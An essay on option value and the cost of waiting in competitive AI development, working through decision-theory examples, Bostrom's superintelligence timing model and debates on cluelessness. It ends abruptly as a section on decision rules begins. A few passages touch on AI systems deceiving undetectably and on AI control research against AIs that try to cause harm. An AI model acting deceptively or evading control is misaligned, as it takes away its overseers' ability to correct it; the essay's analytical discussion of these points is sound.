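# Expiring options and the cost of waiting under competitive AI development

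## Waiting to learn, and how an option can expire

Option value is the extra value of being able to make a choice later, with better information, instead of now. Economists developed the idea to study irreversible investments and environmental projects. It underlies the familiar advice that people who cannot tell whether an action will do good or harm in the long run should wait, learn more and keep their options open. Philosophers, philanthropists and policy analysts have since applied this advice to artificial intelligence (AI), whose long-run effects are about as hard to foresee as those of any technology.

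Waiting to learn can make sense if the choice will still be available later. Someone who acts on poor information may do permanent harm, while someone who waits will probably know more next year and can act then. But companies and states are competing to build more capable AI systems, and one party's patience does not stop the others. If a rival builds the system first, or the moment for an agreement passes, the patient party may learn which choice was right when it can no longer make it. An option expires when its holder loses the choice before using it, and much of the disagreement about waiting is about how likely expiry is and how bad it would be.

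### When the reasons point both ways

The advice to wait appeals most to people facing what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016). They have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, and other reasons to think the opposite, but they cannot see how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

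Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rate it highly because the nets save young children's lives at low cost. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through the children they go on to have. According to *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a later paper on the same problem, a larger population might speed up economic and technological progress, but it might also damage the environment, deplete resources and cause political instability. Together these effects may well outweigh the benefit to the children saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance.

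Some unknown consequences are different. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and so eventually which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. Greaves thinks this should not affect the decision, because for every story in which helping produces the dictator there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The arguments about population are not symmetrical in this way, because they are of different kinds and rest on different evidence. Neither side has won, but that is no reason to treat the arguments as exactly as strong as each other.

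Greaves is tentative about how a rational person should represent this state of mind (one proposal uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one), but is clear that many people in it hold back from giving, or give much less than they otherwise would, because they want more confidence first.

In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a 2019 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, one commenter turned that hesitation into a strategy in which a donor who finds today's evidence too thin to act on saves the money and spends it when better evidence turns up. The commenter credited earlier versions of the point to Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. One of the passages quoted in support gives the arrival of machine intelligence as an opportunity worth saving for. People who replied were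 sceptical and asked why anyone should expect to be less clueless later. People may know more in the future, but whoever inherits a larger fund can also make a larger mistake with it, and a large fund attracts groups with the power to take it.

That argument is still going on. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced the winners of a Forum competition that drew 76 essays on cluelessness. One of the two runners-up, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, favoured research and flexible resources. In the discussion, Vinding added that much of their value comes from being able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the judges, replied that saving and research also have large side effects, perhaps on events that permanently fix the course of the future, and that we understand those effects only coarsely. According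 to Aldred and Tremlett, the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. So it seems unsafe to assume that waiting is neutral, even when nothing threatens the option.

### Why irreversible acts make waiting attractive

People have little reason to wait before doing something they can easily undo, since they can try it and see. They may have good reason to wait if they can't undo it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) considers a firm that might build a factory it could never resell. Next year the price of the factory's product will either rise or fall, and then stay there. On average the factory pays for itself, so under the usual textbook rule the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year, it can see which way the price moved and build only if it rose, so it never owns a factory that loses money. With Pindyck's figures, waiting is better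 even though the firm gives up a year's sales. A firm that invests "kills" its option to wait, as Pindyck puts it, and should count that loss as a cost of investing.

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this kind of reasoning requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more. A firm that will learn nothing by waiting a year only loses a year's sales. The clueless donor may also have no opportunity to learn, because evidence about effects centuries away may never arrive.

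Pindyck adds that the argument for waiting does not apply if the firm can only build today or never. It should then build today, because it has no option left to protect. A firm can face this choice when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a patent or a mining lease is about to run out. The case for waiting is weaker when the firm has less time to delay and when delay costs more.

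Waiting can cause two losses that are easily confused. The cost of waiting is whatever the holder gives up in the meantime, such as the factory's first year of sales, or the lives of patients who die before an AI system helps someone find a treatment. The holder still has the choice after that loss, but loses the choice itself if the option expires. A long wait can cause large losses without any risk of expiry, and a rival can take the market during a short wait in which the holder gives up almost nothing else.

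Pindyck's conclusion is also hard to apply to cluelessness. His firm knows it should build if it must decide now or never, because the factory is profitable on average. A person in complex cluelessness has no such average to go by. For that person, an expiring option weakens the case for waiting but much less obviously strengthens the case for acting.

### Three ways to lose the option

A choice can expire because a rival acts first. For example, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, argues that if liberal democracies restricted AI research out of caution, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it.

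The option to adopt a rule or agreement can also expire because it depends on temporary circumstances, such as a legislative majority, a recent scare or a small number of negotiating parties. Two governments might manage to limit the largest AI training runs while only a few companies can afford them, then be unable to enforce the same limit once costs have fallen.

The decisive event may also come before the research is done, even if the researchers have no rival. For example, a laboratory might need four years to find out whether it can reliably detect deception by AI systems, while systems capable of undetectable deception might be in wide use after two.

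Winter and Bullock note that engineers at some leading AI companies already report that current systems write most of the code for the next ones, which could make progress much faster. Meanwhile, governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If governments begin only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock expect that "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

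The sensible response depends on the kind of expiry. When the threat is a rival, the holder can try to reach an agreement or pre-empt the rival by acting first. Mason and Weeds (2003), in a theoretical study of irreversible investment with an advantage to moving first, found that pre-emption reduces option value and may eliminate it. But pre-emption protects the holder only if going first shuts the rival out, as it does in Pindyck's market with room for one firm, or secures some other lasting advantage. A developer that releases a powerful AI model first does not stop others from releasing one, and may show them that it is possible.

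A closing window is a reason to prepare a proposal sooner, or to accept a rough agreement now instead of a better one later. If research is running late for an event, the remedies are to speed up the research or delay the event, and building the system sooner would make things worse. A shortage of time can therefore support quite different conclusions, depending on whether a window is closing or research is running late.

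### Who is waiting

A developer decides whether to build a system and then whether to release it. Once it has built the system, only the choice about release remains. Winter and Bullock mention Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already built the model before anyone could discuss what to do with it. Winter and Bullock add that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, so the choice about release lay with the company and not with any government.

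Governments hold a different option, whether to legislate, and donors and researchers hold another, what to fund or work on. The same decision can mean waiting for one party and acting for another, so advice to wait is incomplete unless it specifies who should wait. A government that delays legislating leaves developers free to start large training runs, which a moratorium would make them put off. A donor who holds on to money is also waiting, but a campaign that needed it before the end of a legislative session may lose its only chance.

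Keeping an option open can require action. Under the strategy that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build their ability to regulate well later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, model testing and expert staff. They propose that governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money and effort on building this ability.

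One of their examples shows that a change of administration can be enough to end such preparations. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and security measures to the US government. The rule's whole purpose was to keep later choices open, and Winter and Bullock estimated that it would require roughly five companies to each send one email every few months. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the rule, and the government eventually abandoned it.

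### The same argument on both sides

People who want slower AI development can appeal to option value, because a society that waits to build a system can still build it later, but may be unable to go back once it has built it. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, for anyone to copy cannot recall them.

Opponents of early regulation reason in the same way. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the regulator much as Pindyck treats the firm. A regulator can use its authority now or wait until it is clear where the problems are, and hurried laws may get things wrong. Waiting keeps open the choice to regulate, while regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, as Winter and Bullock note.

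Both arguments seem sound as far as they go, but it may be impossible to follow both. If a government holds back and developers build the system, the government keeps its option to regulate, but society loses its option not to build. If the government bans the system, it uses up the first option to protect the second. Option value alone cannot settle the disagreement, since it counts in favor of both choices. The answer depends on which option is more likely to survive a wait and which would be worse to lose.

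Rinehart is fairly relaxed about survival. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. AI is therefore already subject to law, but this is less reassuring for systems that thousands of people have copied, because no agency can recall them as it would a faulty car. He also holds that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. That seems right only if detection leaves enough time to act before the harm occurs.

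The argument for not building also has a weakness, because a developer can hold back only its own system. Its restraint preserves its own choice, but it preserves society's choice only if the other developers also hold back or are far behind.

Anyone who claims that waiting preserves an option, in AI or elsewhere, should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. Who holds the option? A company, a legislature and a donor can each keep a choice open, but seldom on behalf of the others.
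2. What would the holder learn by waiting? Time alone teaches nothing. Someone has to be running the tests or gathering the reports, and the results have to be capable of changing the decision.
3. What could end the option? A rival, a closing window and a decisive event call for different precautions, and some options face no serious threat.
4. What follows if it ends? If a developer holds back and an equally careful competitor builds much the same system a few months later, the world may have lost little. If the competitor is reckless, or if the lost option was the last workable chance of an agreement, the wait could turn out to be the most expensive decision of all.

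## What one decision-maker gains and risks by waiting

A simple calculation can show how much depends on whether an option is still available after waiting, and on what happens if it is not. The calculation assumes a single decision-maker who knows the odds and might lose the option before using it. Analyzing rivals who respond to each other's moves requires game theory instead.

### Where the calculation comes from

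Economists worked out the value of waiting to develop wild land before they worked out the value of waiting to build factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental damage may be permanent and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them to some extent. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists now call the value behind both arguments quasi-option value, which OECD guidance defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

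*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land permanently now, or leave it alone and choose again in the second period, after learning what each use is worth. An owner who ignores the prospect of learning calculates the average value of each use and picks the higher. An owner who expects to learn can plan to pick whichever use turns out better, and so averages the value of the better use across the possible outcomes. This average is never lower than the first owner's, and the difference is the quasi-option value.

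In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm that could build a factory to someone with the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call such opportunities real options. The book's simplest example resembles Pindyck's earlier factory. It costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600, while waiting a year to see the price before deciding is worth $773.

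Fisher showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. Both assume that the option will still be available in the second period. If the firm in the widget example might lose the opportunity during the year and be left with nothing, it should wait only if the opportunity has a better than 78% chance of surviving ($600 divided by $773).

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) considered an investor whose option never expires. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park, which a government can always build later but could hardly undo. If the interest rate is 2% and the benefits fluctuate by about 14% a year with no trend, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

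McDonald and Siegel also considered an innovator whose product could suddenly become worthless because someone else brings out a better one. The option then ends at an unknown date, and they found that a higher chance of this affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate. If the hazard rate, the chance per year that the option ends given that it has not ended yet, is 10%, their formula lowers the required ratio of benefits to cost from 2 to about 1.3. If the option lasts only two years on average, the ratio is about 1.15. In both cases the investor should still wait until benefits exceed the cost, but by a much smaller margin than if the option never expired.

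In this model the investor who loses the option gets nothing. With AI, the result could be a good deal worse than nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose an act will turn out to be worth either +100 or −80, with equal probability. Acting now is worth 10 on average. If the option is certain to remain available, the decision-maker can wait to learn the act's value and then act only if it is +100. Waiting is then worth 50 on average, 40 more than acting now. This difference is the quasi-option value.

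Now suppose the option may expire. Let q be the survival probability, the probability that the information arrives before the option expires. Let F be the fallback value, the value of what happens if the option expires unused. Waiting is then worth

50q + (1 − q)F,

which beats acting now if q is greater than (10 − F)/(50 − F).

If losing the option leaves things as they are, F is 0 and waiting is better whenever q exceeds 0.2, so the holder should wait even if the option will expire in three cases out of four. If a reckless rival steps in and does harm, making F −40, waiting is better only if q exceeds about 0.56. If an equally careful competitor does much the same as the holder would have done, F is 10 and waiting is better at any positive q, because the holder loses nothing by being late.

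The survival probability depends on a race between learning and expiry. Let the information arrive at a constant rate m and the option expire at a constant hazard rate h, independently of each other. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(m+h)t), and the chance that the information arrives in the next instant is m times the length of that instant. Adding up over all times gives

q = m/(m + h).

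Suppose the information takes four years on average to arrive and the option takes two to expire. Then m is 0.25 a year, h is 0.5, and q is one third. With F = 0, waiting is worth about 17, so the holder should wait even though the option will probably expire first. With F = −40, waiting is worth −10, so the holder should act. If the information still takes four years on average, waiting is justified only when the option lasts more than one year on average with F = 0, or more than five years with F = −40.

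Discounting the future at 5% a year does not change the holder's best choice, whether F = 0 or F = −40. At a discount rate r, waiting is worth (50m + Fh)/(m + h + r). A 5% rate lowers this value from 16.7 to 15.6 when F = 0, and raises it from −10 to −9.4 when F = −40, because the future harm from expiry is also discounted. When F = 0, acting now is better only if the discount rate exceeds 50% a year.

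When F is 0, h and r appear in the formula only as a sum, which matches McDonald and Siegel's finding about interest rates. They have different effects when F is negative, because faster expiry makes the harm more likely and brings it sooner, while a higher discount rate makes it count for less. Someone who treats the risk of a reckless rival as equivalent to a higher discount rate will therefore underestimate it.

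### Where the example can mislead

With constant rates, the research always has some chance of finishing next month, but real projects tend to have a minimum length. If the research takes exactly four years and only the expiry date is random, q falls from 0.33 to about 0.14, and the holder should act even with F = 0. If the option also expires after exactly two years, q is zero. McDonald and Siegel left out options with a known final date because the mathematics usually has no exact solution, but patents and legislative sessions have such dates.

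The example also assumes that research always gives the right answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, a holder who follows it gets 32 on average instead of 50. The required q then rises from 0.2 to 0.31 when F = 0, and from 0.56 to 0.69 when F = −40.

Faster AI progress need not change q, because q depends only on the ratio of the learning rate to the expiry rate. If better AI tools double the speed of both safety research and rivals, q stays the same. Shorter timelines weaken the case for waiting when expiry speeds up more than learning does.

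A more serious problem is that acting now may not stop the rival. If the rival will do 40 units of harm whatever the holder does, the harm is the same under both choices. The holder should then decide as if F were 0, which means waiting when q is one third. If a timely decision would halve the chance of the harm, the holder should use F = −20, and waiting is better when q exceeds about 0.43. People who argue for going first often count the whole loss against waiting, when they should count only the part the holder could have prevented.

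The example can also overstate the value of waiting. It assigns a payoff of zero when the holder learns that the act is harmful and refrains, which assumes that nobody else goes ahead. If the rival still does 40 units of harm, an informed decision is worth 30 instead of 50, and q must exceed 0.71 to justify waiting. Evidence of harm is therefore most useful when it also leads the rival to refrain, which is a reason to share it.

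Acting may also speed up rivals, which affects later choices, such as the one about release. If the project prompts rivals to work twice as fast, h rises from 0.5 to 1, and q for a later choice with the same odds falls from one third to one fifth. With F = 0, waiting and acting are worth the same at that value of q. A developer who starts building early to keep control of later decisions may therefore have less time for each of them.

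A limited trial may be better than either committing fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system across its business, run a limited trial or wait for better technology. The trial brings no direct return, but it builds knowledge, and the firm can still abandon the project. Running the trial is better than waiting exactly when the knowledge is worth more than the trial costs. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, also finds that faster technical progress can be a reason to delay full installation, because an early system may be unable to use much of the later improvement. But the model leaves out competition, so the firm never loses its option.

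Adding expiry makes trials harder to justify in some cases and more useful in others. In the worked example with F = −40, suppose running a trial subtracts 3 from the payoff. If the trial doubles the speed of learning, q rises from one third to one half and the trial is worth only 2, so acting now is still better. If it triples the speed, q rises to 0.6 and the trial is worth 11, which is slightly better than acting now.

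A trial must also be as reversible as it looks. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on whether an act's effects would fade on their own and whether anyone could deliberately undo them. A company can switch off a private test of an AI model, but if the test has shown competitors that a technique works, they will still know that after the test ends.

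### Superintelligence as a risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more elaborate calculation of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to cure disease and ageing, so in his view people will die during a delay who could have been saved. Delay also allows time for safety research, which makes the launch less likely to kill everyone. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who refuses to play is safe.

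Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

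That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be one in three. The calculation is also of little use in deciding whether to wait, since launching now may be better than never launching but much worse than launching in ten years.

Bostrom therefore goes on to ask when to launch, assuming that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. His solution is to launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

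(d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + s),

where d₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), d₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table gives the delays, in years, that follow from this formula.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
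| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

An early launch can make sense when safety progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If safety work reduces risk by 10% a year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, because after that the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the added safety.

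Other assumptions change the best launch date, but seldom by much. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to about 11.3 years if people value each year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to about 6.7 years. Even if life were infinitely better, the delay would be about 3.6 years, because people would want to improve their chances of reaching it.

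Bostrom also finds that people should wait somewhat longer if they value each additional year of life less than the one before. Giving priority to the worst off generally favors a shorter wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and many of them could not survive a long wait.

### Moving fast, then pausing

The later models drop the assumption that safety work always proceeds at the same speed. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence, and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, a developer has a system ready but holds it back, so researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

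He expects this to produce very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. He then expects progress to slow to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and after that to become very slow. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause after AGI becomes available lasts months or a few years.

If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, they should often speed up. In one case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. In some other cases they should hurry towards AGI and then pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," because a month of safety work is worth more once the system exists.

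The best length of the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. If systems close to AGI helped terrorists make biological weapons, for example, more people would die during the wait, and the pause should be shorter. Effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer one. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than would die during a ten-year wait at present.

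In most of these models, waiting makes the system safer, but nobody learns how safe it is. The model with safety tests is closer to the idea of option value. In that model, the system's risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Systems with a 10% or 20% risk usually pass, so the tests mainly identify very risky systems.

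With such tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has already promised investors a release date may learn a lot from a failed test but have little option left to delay.

### Objections to the calculation

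In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a successful superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously, but he finds the paper he is criticizing reckless. He objects that it counts only existing people, and mostly only their well-being. People also have preferences about the world beyond their own well-being, and many care about future generations. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

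Häggström also points to cases in which an immediate launch is optimal under the model despite a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic timing model, this happens only when safety work makes almost no progress. If the risk fell by even 0.1% a year, the same formula would give a delay of about 17 years. The extreme cases are therefore less representative than they sound, although a 19% risk of killing everyone would be enough for his argument.

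Häggström's strongest point may be about consent. Bostrom's calculation covers everyone on Earth, but Häggström notes that it leaves out whether they agree. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The comparison with surgery makes it easy to miss the question of who holds the option, because a patient both takes the risk and decides whether to have the operation.

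Häggström expects readers to take away a general argument for speed, and Bostrom to escape blame by saying that he was only working out the consequences of one view. He calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means retreating from a bold claim to a modest one whenever someone attacks the bold one.

In online comments on the paper, Bostrom replied to similar criticism in roughly that way. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a better, more complex view and so was worth studying separately. When a critic complained that the paper should have stated its key assumption up front, he asked whether it could be further up front than in the title, which includes the words "for Existing People." He also argued that governments put little weight on people not yet conceived, and that his earlier papers, which counted all future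 generations, were even further from how governments decide.

Those replies mostly answer the charge of concealment, because the paper states its limits and says that it does not by itself support any policy. But its best lines, about surgery and about everyone dying if nobody builds AGI, omit those limits, and people are likely to repeat them without the caveats.

The results also depend heavily on whose interests count. Another commenter supposed that existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this assumption roughly doubles the delay, from 9.4 years to almost 20, and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best if all future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk. He had planned to analyze that case, but left it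 for future work that he said might never get done.

Other omissions matter even if only existing people count. The model's worst outcome is death, but several commenters mentioned outcomes that could be worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The model also uses averages. Bostrom says in a footnote that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that, on that reading, a launch that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years of life each could pass the test.

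Bostrom also does not estimate how likely medical progress is without superintelligence, although he shows how such progress would change the best launch date. If anti-ageing research has a good chance of succeeding within the next few decades, his main calculations overstate the harm of delay.

### Whether the pause would survive

Bostrom's models include no rival. He says they treat the launch date like a knob that someone can turn, and acknowledges that nobody has such control. In the models, the option to launch never expires, but people who die during the wait lose their chance to benefit.

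This matters most for the pause at the end. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new law or enforcement agency and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and he expects the most useful safety work to take an initial burst of a few weeks or months, then about another year. A front-runner might complete the initial burst and little of the rest.

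Hurrying towards AGI makes the pause longer only if the leader pulls further ahead. If everyone hurries, they all arrive sooner with much the same gaps between them, and governments have less time to prepare.

A government could impose a longer pause, or several could agree on one. Bostrom warns that such a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work towards less scrupulous developers or military programs, or become permanent. These risks have to be weighed against the likelihood that a voluntary pause will be too short.

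The worked example gives a rough idea of how long a lead must be to justify a pause. Suppose a developer has a finished system with the same odds as before, +100 or −80, and that decisive tests and a competitor's arrival each take six months on average. Then q is one half. If the competitor is harmless and F is 0, pausing is worth 25, so the developer should pause. If the competitor is reckless and F is −40, pausing is worth only 5, and releasing now is better if it would prevent the harm. In that case, the lead would have to last more than seven and a half months on average to justify the pause.

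The developer might do better to lengthen its lead than to use it up. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest computing centers were idle. If such a deal increased the average time until the competitor's arrival from six months to a year, q would rise to two thirds. Pausing would then be worth 20 even with a reckless competitor, twice as much as releasing at once.

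## Whether a closing window gives a clueless agent a reason to act

In the worked example, the act had an even chance of turning out well. People in complex cluelessness have no such probability, and any single figure they picked would be arbitrary. They may still know that an opportunity is about to disappear, but that alone may not give them a reason to act.

### A range of probabilities

Philosophers often represent cluelessness with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability with the set of all those that seem reasonable given the evidence. They usually add a strict rule that one act is better than another only if it is better on every probability in the set. If each act is better on some of them, the two acts are incomparable.

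If two acts were equally good, the slightest change to one would settle the choice between them, but if they are incomparable, a slight change normally doesn't, because each is still much better under some of the agent's probability assignments. So a closing window can make waiting a good deal worse without making it worse than acting.

In the earlier example, the act is worth +100 or −80. If p, the chance of the good outcome, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, acting now has an expected value of 180p − 80, which ranges from −26 to +46. Never acting is worth 0, which is within that range, so the two options are incomparable.

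If the option is certain to survive, waiting is worth 100p, which is between 30 and 70. That is at least 24 more than acting now is worth, for every p from 0.3 to 0.7. So people who have no idea whether an act is good can still have a clear reason to wait and find out.

Now suppose the option survives with probability q, and losing it leaves things as they are, so F is 0. Waiting is then worth 100pq. To be better on every probability, waiting must beat acting even at p = 0.7, where acting is worth 46. So 70q must exceed 46, which means q must be above about 0.66. For any lower q, waiting and acting are incomparable. Even at q = 0, acting isn't better on every probability, because at p = 0.3 it is worth −26 and waiting is worth 0.

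With a single probability of one half, the holder should wait if q is above 0.2 and act if it is below. As q falls, the clueless holder loses the clear reason to wait at a much higher q, and never gains a clear reason to act. Suppose a donor learns that a legislative session will probably end before a study of some proposal is finished. This makes waiting for the study less promising, but it is no evidence that the proposal would do good, which the donor was unsure of to begin with.

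The donor still has a reason not to give up on the study. If the study costs nothing, waiting with even a small chance of learning in time is worth more than never acting, under every probability assignment.

These thresholds depend heavily on the ends of the range for p. If the highest reasonable value of p is 0.6, waiting is better whenever q exceeds 0.47. If it is 0.8, q must exceed 0.8. People may also be unsure about q. Someone who thinks q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 cannot say that waiting is better in the original example, because waiting is not better when q is 0.5.

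### When losing the option does harm

A harmful fallback can give the agent a reason to act, but only if it is bad enough. The table assumes that acting now would prevent the harm.

| Fallback value (F) | Waiting is better on every probability if q is above | Acting is better on every probability if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | never |
| −20 | 0.73 | never |
| −40 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| −80 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

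Between the two thresholds, acting and waiting are incomparable. Acting can be clearly better only if F is below −26, the value of acting under the least favorable probability. With F at −40, a holder whose only probability is one half should act whenever q is below 0.56, but the clueless holder has a clear reason to act only when the odds are at least four to one that the option will expire first.

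Even that requires a firm view of the fallback, F. If F could be anywhere from −40 to +10, acting is never clearly better, because F could reasonably be above −26. Anyone who is clueless about the long-run effects of their own AI system will usually be clueless about a rival's too, since the same unanswered questions affect both.

An important exception arises when the rival would do the same thing the holder is considering, but less carefully, so that the result is 10 points worse whatever the value of p. The uncertainty about the act then affects both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels out. Acting is better for every value of p if q is below about 0.15, and waiting is better if q is above about 0.29. A developer who says that someone will build the system anyway, and less safely, is relying on this argument. It seems to me the best case for pre-emption under cluelessness, but it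 depends on two claims that are often disputed: that the developer's version is better on every reasonable view, and that building it would stop the rival's version instead of adding another.

A clueless agent can also still rank some options. The earlier example included a trial that subtracted 3 points and tripled the speed of learning, which raised q from one third to 0.6. With F at −40, the trial beats plain waiting by 16 to 26 points at every probability, though it is incomparable with acting now. So people who cannot say whether to wait or act may still be able to judge faster research better than slower research.

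### Whether waiting has side effects

When the option will remain available, the case for waiting is clear and does not depend on any particular probability. One entry in the Forum competition on cluelessness defended waiting on similar grounds, as deference to one's better-informed later self, provided that waiting does not remove the choice or have consequences of its own large enough to dominate the comparison.

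Expiry violates the first condition. DiGiovanni, whose argument the competition invited people to attack, denies that anyone can count on the second.

DiGiovanni's 2025 argument starts from what he calls unawareness. Many possible consequences of our acts have not occurred to us in any detail, and some have not occurred to us at all. According to his 2026 summary, someone who prefers one act on impartial grounds must in some sense expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. He thinks our grasp of consequences across the whole future is too coarse to support any such expectation.

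People who accept much of this often fall back on saving money, doing research or preventing lock-in, in which the future's course is permanently set. DiGiovanni sees side effects in saving and research, some of them quite ordinary. A donor who saves may inspire others to save money they would otherwise have spent on something urgent and valuable, and their option to fund it may then expire. A researcher who spends time looking for a robust plan may become attached to a bad one. DiGiovanni concedes that such effects look like nitpicks, but argues that they look small only because we give special weight to the effects we intend.

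When we try to prevent lock-in, we may misjudge which outcome is better, and we may also misjudge whether our efforts lead towards it. DiGiovanni illustrates the first problem with AI control, research on using AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. In one set of what he calls wild guesses, this work makes it 2 percentage points less likely that an AI's values become permanent and 1 point more likely that those of benevolent humans do. If the AI's future is worth 0.7, the work does good when the human future is worth 2 but harm when it is worth only 0.2. He considers both figures for the human future reasonable, because humans and AI systems might differ in how they reflect on their values or deal with other civilizations.

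A later essay on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter especially, applies the same reasoning to option value. It introduces the term "determinative unawareness" for cases in which whether an act is good depends on possibilities we have not thought of. Preserving humanity's options is good only if the people who inherit them use them well enough to outweigh any harm done in preserving them. Someone who does not know whether it is good for those people to exist has no obvious reason to think it good to make them richer or better informed. According to the essay, a discovery could change this. For example, if harmful civilizations tended to destroy themselves before industrializing, our survival would be evidence that our civilization is not harmful.

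In the worked example, waiting is ahead by at least 24 when the option is certain to survive, so side effects worth up to 10 in either direction do not change the verdict. They do raise the required q from 0.66 to 0.8. If side effects could be worth −30, waiting and acting would be incomparable even with no risk of expiry.

How much expiry matters therefore depends on the goal. DiGiovanni accepts that we can usually judge local matters well enough. A regulator who wants to prevent a specific kind of fraud over the next five years can probably ignore the indirect effects of a few months' study, so the main objection to waiting is that options may expire. For someone trying to improve the whole future, expiry may be a secondary objection, because DiGiovanni's argument would leave waiting unsupported even if no option ever expired.

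### Rules that always give an answer

Some critics think the rule is too demanding because it requires an act to be better on every probability assignment. They also think it leaves too many cases undecided to be much help when a deadline is approaching.

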